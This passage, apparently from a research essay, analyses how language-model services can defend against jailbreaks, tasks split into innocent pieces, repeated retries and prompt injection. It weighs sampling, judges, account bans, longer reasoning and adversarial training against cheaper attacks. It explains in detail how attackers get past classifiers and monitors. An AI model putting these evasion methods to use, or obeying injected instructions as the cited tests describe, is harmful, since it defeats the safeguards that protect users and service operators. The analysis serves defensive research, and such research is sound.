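or zero if that is negative. B is the expected number of harmless requests that the service blocks. For D, one takes the number of harmless requests for each task's least-requested piece and adds these numbers up. The service does best to block that piece, because any missing piece spoils the attack and blocking this one affects the fewest people. In a set of 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests, D was 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore mean refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests, and a service willing to refuse only 1% would leave attack success at about 94% or more.

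The limit is much less severe if harmless users have established accounts and the attacker has to use new ones, because the service can then be stricter with new accounts. In the best case, it could stop every one-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of the harmless requests.

Retries remove most of this advantage. To stop an attacker who tries each piece R times, a service has to block that piece R times. Harmless newcomers who ask for the same piece also retry, and the service has to keep refusing them too. If the service can refuse at most 1% of harmless requests, attack success in the favourable arrangement rises from zero with one attempt per piece to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

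From the attacker's side, this is the retry formula again, applied to each piece in turn. If the best way of asking for piece i gets through with probability r_i, and each of R attempts is independent, the chance of getting every piece is

[1 − (1 − r₁)^R] × [1 − (1 − r₂)^R] × …,

with one factor per piece. For example, with three pieces that each get through 20% of the time, the chance is 0.8% with one attempt per piece and 71% with ten. The attacker can also learn which way of asking works best. In simulations, a standard learning method that saw only whether the service had allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. The service learns less from the same exchange, because a block doesn't reveal whether the person it stopped was an attacker.

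Practical defences did worse than the theoretical ideal. Sun and colleagues allowed each defence to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. On kinds of task the defences had not seen, every defence within those limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. In a control test that was easier for the defences, a simple word-based classifier held attack success to 8.75% on one attempt, but one retry raised it to 98.75%.

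One of the failed defences, adapted from the monitor by Davis Brown and colleagues, blocked nothing within these limits. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests used different harmless traffic. Davis Brown's team hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, where a group of related suspicious requests is unusual. Sun's team surrounded them with harmless requests for the same functions, so a group of related requests was weak evidence of an attack. Nobody outside the companies knows which mix is closer to real traffic. Sun and colleagues generated their harmless requests for the experiment, so their figures don't show how often real attacks are surrounded by similar harmless requests.

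Their argument also applies much less to a best-of-N attack. It depends on harmless users making the same requests as the attacker, which is plausible for a function that reads a file but not for hundreds of disguised versions of a request for a weapon. Someone who repeats a forbidden request gives the service better evidence of an attack than someone who asks for a harmful task in many innocent pieces. Sun and colleagues conclude that stopping the attacker who splits up the task requires information or controls from outside the conversation, such as reliable links between accounts, payment or rate limits.

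### Records, vetted access and fast updates

Monitoring over time requires a service to keep records. If it deletes them after a month, an attacker who waits a month starts again with a clean history. Keeping them longer puts more of harmless users' writing at risk of theft or misuse. Chen and colleagues proposed storing queries for a limited time, and only as the short lists of numbers, partly to protect privacy. A language-model service could do the same to recognise repeated requests, but a reviewer judging whether a banned user was really an attacker will usually need the text.

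Vetted access gives a separate route to the engineers and scientists whose work would otherwise be wrongly flagged most often, so the service can be stricter with everyone else. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards. The company also has a verification programme for people who need Opus 4.8 for security work that could serve either attack or defence. In June it was introducing a similar programme for biologists who want to use Mythos 5. Attackers have more to gain from stealing an approved account, so the company still has to monitor how these accounts are used.

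Fable 5 also reduces the harm from false positives. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of being refused, so a security engineer may get a worse answer but can usually keep working. This makes a sensitive classifier easier to justify, but it would not justify banning people based on the same flags.

Anthropic accepts that some attacks on its classifiers will succeed and tries to shorten the time for which they keep working. For cybersecurity, it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and it promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Its protections against chemical and biological misuse also include threat intelligence, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and ways to respond rapidly to new ones.

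There is some evidence that updates slow attackers down. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside testers, found a way past an early version of the cybersecurity safeguards and used it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. It then needed five days to adapt the method to the version that Anthropic released. A developer that changes its classifiers more often than every five days could make some attacks unusable for much of the time. But a developer can only respond to attacks it knows about, so an attack that someone finds privately and uses rarely may keep working for much longer.

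Restrictions on attackers also affect what a test measures. By early June, participants in a public competition had made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and Anthropic estimates that this took them about 1,000 hours. Only two attempts succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. The participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back or start again, and it completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single questions about hacking in only a few hours. After about two more days, they got it to carry out some multi-step attacks, though not reliably.

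## Who gains as sampling gets cheaper?

When models become cheaper to run, an attacker can make more attempts for the same money, and a service can draw and check more answers to each request. The same price cut can still help one side more, because the attacker's extra attempts and the service's extra samples change the risk in different ways.

### How fast prices are falling

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. They calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks at different dates. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question,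 about 1/725 of the cost.

Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the overall fall at 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance, so 13-fold is a reasonable but rough working figure.

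Neither attackers nor defenders get exactly this discount. The estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, while an attacker who wants help from the newest model has to pay that model's current price. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium when they first reach a new level, until competition removes it. Losing that premium makes attempts cheaper for customers, including attackers, but it doesn't reduce what the company itself pays to generate extra answers.

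### N attempts against n samples

Suppose that the attacker makes N attempts at one goal, and that the service draws n answers to each request and releases one only if all n pass its judge (the veto rule). In the earlier worked example, each answer to a harmful request had an 11.3% chance of passing, and a 1.8% chance of being unsafe and passing. If the samples are independent, the risk per attempt is

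r(n) = 0.018 × 0.113^(n − 1),

and the attacker's chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − r(n))^N.

This chance is roughly N × r(n) while it is small, so ten times as many attempts give ten times the risk. Each extra sample per request, however, divides the risk by about 8.8. The service therefore needs only about 1.2 more samples per request (log 13 / log 8.8) to offset a 13-fold increase in N.

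| Samples per request (n) | 1,000 attempts | 13,000 attempts | 169,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.5% | 95% | about 100% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 28.7% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 39% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.4% | 5.5% |

The columns are a year apart for an attacker who spends the same amount each year while prices fall 13-fold a year. If the service starts with three samples and adds one a year, the risk rises from 20.5% to 28.7% and then 39%. If it adds two a year, the risk drops quickly. For the same money, the service could buy 13 times as many samples each year as the year before.

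Under a veto, the service could not use all 39 samples that the same money would buy after a year, because it would wrongly refuse too many requests. With the same judge as before, it would refuse 14% of harmless requests with three samples, 26% with six, and 86% with 39.

A majority rule avoids this problem. Requiring five passes out of nine instead of two out of three cuts unsafe releases from 0.56% of attempts to 0.025%, and wrongful refusals from 0.7% of harmless requests to 0.003%. The six extra samples more than offset a 13-fold increase in attempts and also make the service less frustrating to use.

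On these assumptions the defender wins easily. But the argument needs three premises, and an attacker has a good objection to each:

1. Extra samples fail independently.
2. The service can afford them.
3. Cheaper computation gives the attacker more attempts, but not better ones.

### Blind spots that every sample shares

Suppose that one attack variant in 10,000 hits a blind spot, meaning that the model gives an unsafe answer every time and the judge passes it every time. With b for the share of such variants, the attacker's chance becomes

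P = 1 − [(1 − b)(1 − r(n))]^N.

The attacker's chance of success can't fall below 1 − (1 − b)^N, however many samples the service draws. For 10,000 attempts, that minimum is 63%. With three samples per request, the attacker's chance is 96%. A fourth sample lowers it to 72% and a fifth to 64%, but more samples after that barely reduce it. To offset a 13-fold increase in attempts, the service would have to remove 12 out of every 13 blind spots, which is much harder than drawing 1.2 more samples.

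The results for Saffron-1 suggest that the samples in real defences are far from independent. When Qiu and colleagues widened its search from one partial answer to two, attack success fell from 82.7% to 74.2%. If each further addition had cut success by the same proportion, attack success would have been about 0.1% at a width of 64, but it was 33.6%. On average, each doubling of the width removed only about 14% of the remaining successes. At that rate, a search 13 times as wide would remove a little over 40% of them.

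That comparison is somewhat unfair to defenders, because Saffron-1 always had to release an answer and its candidate answers shared openings. Requests also vary in difficulty, which flattens the curve for defenders as it does for attackers.

The defender's best response is to add a different check rather than draw more samples from the same one. Suppose a second judge, built on another model, shares one in a hundred of the first judge's blind spots. Only one variant in a million then gets past both, and an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of success. No number of extra samples from the original system could reduce the risk this far. Since many jailbreaks work on models from several developers, the overlap may be much larger than one in a hundred, and a service should measure it before relying on the second judge.

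### Paying to protect everyone's requests

An attacker pays only for the attack, while the service has to protect all its traffic. If one request in 10,000 is hostile and the service draws two extra samples for every request, it draws 20,000 extra samples per hostile request. Lower prices don't change this ratio, because they reduce both sides' bills.

The service may still be able to afford the extra samples. Going from one sample to three triples the cost of generating answers, which cancels about five months of price falls if prices drop 13-fold a year. The total cost also hardly depends on the number of attacks. If attackers make 13 times as many attempts and ordinary traffic stays the same, the defence uses about 1,500 extra samples per hostile request instead of 20,000. Competition may be the bigger obstacle, since a rival that skips the extra samples can charge less.

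Judging adds to the cost. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate the computation for each call to a model as

2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens).

In the experiments, the judge typically processed around 2,000 tokens to assess an answer of 180 to 320 tokens. By this formula, if the judge is as large as the protected model, judging an answer takes several times as much computation as writing it. A service that draws many samples therefore needs a small judge, which may make more mistakes.

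A cheaper plan is to draw extra samples only for suspicious requests. Suppose that a quick classifier picks out 95% of hostile requests and 1% of harmless ones, and that the service draws two extra samples for each. The cost falls from 20,000 extra samples per hostile request to about 200. But 5% of attacks still face only one sample, so the average risk per attempt is

0.05 × 1.8% + 0.95 × 0.023% ≈ 0.11%.

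That is 16 times better than using one sample for everyone and five times worse than using three. Most of the remaining risk comes from attacks that the classifier missed, so drawing ten or a hundred samples for the suspicious requests would barely reduce it. Attackers will also look for wordings that the classifier misses, which would raise the 5% miss rate.

The service could also respond to a flag by checking all later requests from that account more thoroughly. A toxicologist with several false flags would then get slower answers instead of being banned. As with a ban, though, an attacker can get around this by opening a new account.

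Selective checking also lets an attacker waste the service's money by sending requests that look suspicious. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) surveys attacks that make reasoning models compute for far longer than a task requires. A fixed cap on computation limits the damage, but it can cut off hard, legitimate requests. The survey favours budgets that adjust to the difficulty of the request, but warns that most such methods have not yet been shown to work against attackers who adapt.

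### Better attempts as well as more of them

When computation is cheap, an attacker can use it to plan each attempt. *GPT-Red* (2026) compared N independent attempts with an automated attacker that made N attempts in sequence and could reason about each reply before the next attempt. Both succeeded more often with more computation. The sequential attacker did better with the same number of queries, especially when that number was large. An attacker like this searches for blind spots instead of waiting to hit one by chance, so the one-in-10,000 rate in the model would rise as the search went on.

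A developer can run the same search before releasing a model, with full access to the model and no risk of being banned. *GPT-Red* is meant for adversarial training, in which developers train a model to resist attacks that have worked against it. But the developer has to find nearly all the blind spots, while an attacker needs only one, so I expect this to raise the cost of an attack more often than it prevents one.

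Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the effort needed for a successful attack in computation instead of attempts, with a limit of ten queries per goal. They compared three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. From the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion-parameter one, the computation needed to succeed on half the goals rose 20-fold for GCG, an attack that requires access to the model's internals. It rose only 2.8-fold for ready-made jailbreak templates, which anyone can send, and their success rate after ten queries fell slightly, from 99% to 94%.

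Additional safety training also did little to protect a small Qwen3 model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites its request needed 43% more computation and the templates needed 16% more, while GCG became more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, not to achieve perfect robustness. That makes sense if the added costs last, but if prices fell 13-fold a year, the fall would cancel a 2.8-fold increase in computation in about five months and a 43% increase in less than two.

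### The case for the attacker

The argument that cheaper sampling helps attackers rests on three assumptions: computation is the main cost of an attack, the attacker can recognise a success, and one success is enough.

Computation is often a small part of an attack's cost. The attack in the earlier example needs 1,000 attempts and, under a first-flag ban, 500 accounts at a dollar each. At one cent per attempt, it costs $510. If the price per attempt falls 13-fold, it costs about $501. Without bans, the same fall would cut the cost from $10 to 77 cents.

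Extra samples make bans more effective. If one more independent sample cuts the attack's success rate by a factor of 8.8 and leaves the flag rate unchanged, the attacker needs about 4,400 accounts instead of 500. The service's extra samples get cheaper every year, but the attacker's extra accounts don't. A shared blind spot weakens this effect too, because extra samples don't lower the success rate of an attack that exploits one.

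Cheaper sampling doesn't reduce the attacker's risk of exposure either. Every flagged attempt leaves a record that may help the service link accounts or identify the person behind them, and 13 times as many attempts leave many more records. The attacker's best response is to practise on a downloaded model, which works only if the attacks transfer. In one test by Ehghaghi and colleagues, strings optimised on one open model worked against another for 15% of harmful goals. That rate is poor for a single attack, but it may be enough for an attacker who can generate new strings cheaply and privately.

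Success is easier to recognise for some goals than for others. Cheaper models can help an attacker test whether code runs. They help much less with a laboratory procedure, where checking an answer takes materials, skill and time that don't get cheaper when computation does. An attacker who can check only five answers gains little from being able to collect 13 times as many.

An attacker with a single goal needs only one success, but a universal jailbreak may be worth much more because it can be reused. If an attacker finds one after 10,000 attempts and uses it for 100 goals, the search averages only 100 attempts per goal. The defender can try to find and block the jailbreak before it has been used that often. Cheaper computation lets the service search more of its old traffic for the jailbreak, but only after someone has noticed it.

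### Letting the model think for longer

A service can also use extra computation for longer reasoning before the model answers. Drawing n samples repeats the same process n times, so a mistake that the process makes reliably will appear in every sample. Longer reasoning changes the process itself. For example, the model may identify halfway through that an instruction came from a web page and not from the user, and take that into account in everything it writes afterwards. Longer reasoning also needs no judge to choose between finished answers. But the reasoning steps have to run one after another, while samples can run at the same time, and a misreading near the start can make everything that follows wrong.

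In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested how longer reasoning affected attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either model against them. In some tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker used that block to try to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. In others, instructions planted on a web page told the model to output a particular word. In most of these tests, attack success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

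An automated attacker that could rephrase requests for harmful information succeeded within a few attempts at every level of model reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguous rules than to a failure of robustness. The attacker would remove the obvious harmful purpose from a request, and answering the new version might not break the model's policy, even if the grader counted the answer as harmful. More reasoning helps a model apply a rule only when the rule clearly covers the case.

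Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. This roughly twofold increase is a modest gain for defenders next to a 13-fold fall in price, though these attempts depended more on human time than on computation.

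Zaremba and colleagues then tried the testers' successful prompts at the other levels, which tested whether the levels shared weaknesses. The share that still worked was 36% at the lowest level and 30% at the next, then 21%, 20% and 19%. With 80 prompts per level, the differences among the last three are too small to be meaningful. But the levelling-off is what we would expect if about a fifth of these prompts exploited a weakness that extra reasoning doesn't fix.

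Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though the prompt mostly failed on o1-preview. They also found that the model sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones. Monitors can watch for unusually short or long reasoning, but a service can't assume that longer reasoning is safer.

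### When longer reasoning doesn't help

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later varied the reasoning length of 12 open models from 100 to 16,000 tokens and found the same split between clear and ambiguous tasks. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It also became better at protecting secrets in its instructions. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

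The gains depend on hiding the reasoning from the attacker. If each visible token has at least a small chance of revealing something harmful, the retry formula applies with tokens in place of attempts, so a longer chain is riskier. When Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. An injection attacker usually wants the agent to act, and a bad idea in the reasoning may never lead to an action, so this drop matters less than it sounds. Visible reasoning is a greater risk when it contains secrets or dangerous instructions, which an attacker can simply read.

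Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. If a model can use tools while it reasons, a bad step may take effect before the model can reconsider. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, the share of attacks that one model resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues leave open whether several parallel samples would have the same weakness as one long chain. They probably would if each sample could use tools before a judge checked it, since each would be another chance to do damage.

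In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that extra reasoning helps mainly when training has already made a model fairly robust. They cite a result from Zaremba and colleagues, in which images that attackers had altered to fool Google's Bard also fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time. At the highest level of reasoning, the images still fooled it 39% of the time. Longer reasoning doesn't help much if a model has misread the image.

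To test this explanation, McDonald and colleagues retrained the image-processing part of an open model to cope with altered images. Longer reasoning had given the original model little protection, but it helped the retrained model significantly. In another test, they told three models to ignore text in an image while an attacker adjusted the image to defeat them. The instruction made the most robust model much harder to attack and the least robust one slightly easier. Cheap computation therefore seems to add most to defences that already work, so it mainly helps developers that have invested in training.

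### Computation spent on training

Developers can instead spend the savings on adversarial training, which they pay for once rather than on every request. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared the returns on attack and defence across models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their tests used models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, because even tiny models can do this well.

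At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker had the advantage. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the computation to restore the old success rate, so attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled theirs. But the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think that large, adversarially trained models could eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. Increasing size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On one task, the attack success rate fell from nearly 100% for the smallest model to below 20% for the largest, but on another, some much larger models did worse than smaller ones.

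Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on adversarial training. The computation needed to hold attack success below 10% rose as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much adversarial training, so the defence would take a shrinking share of the developer's budget as models grow. This fits the more hopeful findings of Howe and colleagues, but it concerns a fixed level of attack. Canale makes no claim about leading models. He also proves that if several kinds of risk grow at different rates, curves fitted to small models will underestimate how fast the total burden grows for large ones.

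These comparisons don't account for how often each side must spend the computation. The attacker in the experiments optimised a separate string for each input, while the developer trained once to protect against all of them. A developer facing many attackers can therefore accept a smaller benefit from each unit of computation. A universal jailbreak would reverse this, because attackers could share the computation needed to find it.

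### Hosted models, downloadable models and agents

On a hosted model, cheaper computation favours the defender if the checks have different blind spots, new accounts are expensive and the attacker can't easily verify an answer. A request for specialised technical help on a service that checks identities nearly meets these conditions. The attacker gains if accounts are free, the service repeats the same check and success is easy to recognise. This is the case for much everyday forbidden material, such as abusive messages, and few companies have much reason to triple their costs to prevent it.

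With a downloadable model, the attacker gets nearly all of the benefit, because users can leave out defences such as extra samples, judges and account limits. Qiu and colleagues accept that their method works only for closed models. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. If that gap holds, a hosted defence protects a given ability for about a year before people can get something similar without the defence. That delay may be valuable, but drawing more samples won't extend it.

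In prompt injection, the victims pay for the attempts, because their own agents read the planted text. Lower prices will probably mean more agents reading more pages, so the number of attempts, N, grows even if the attacker spends nothing more. If the planted text exploits a blind spot that the agents share, extra samples won't protect any of them.

However, extra computation also has its best record as a defence in agents. Longer reasoning helped most on tasks with clear rules, and the rule for agents is usually clear, since they should follow the user and not a web page. The service can also save its extra samples and second judge for just before the agent sends money or private data. Agents do this far less often than they read pages, and it is where a mistake does the most damage.
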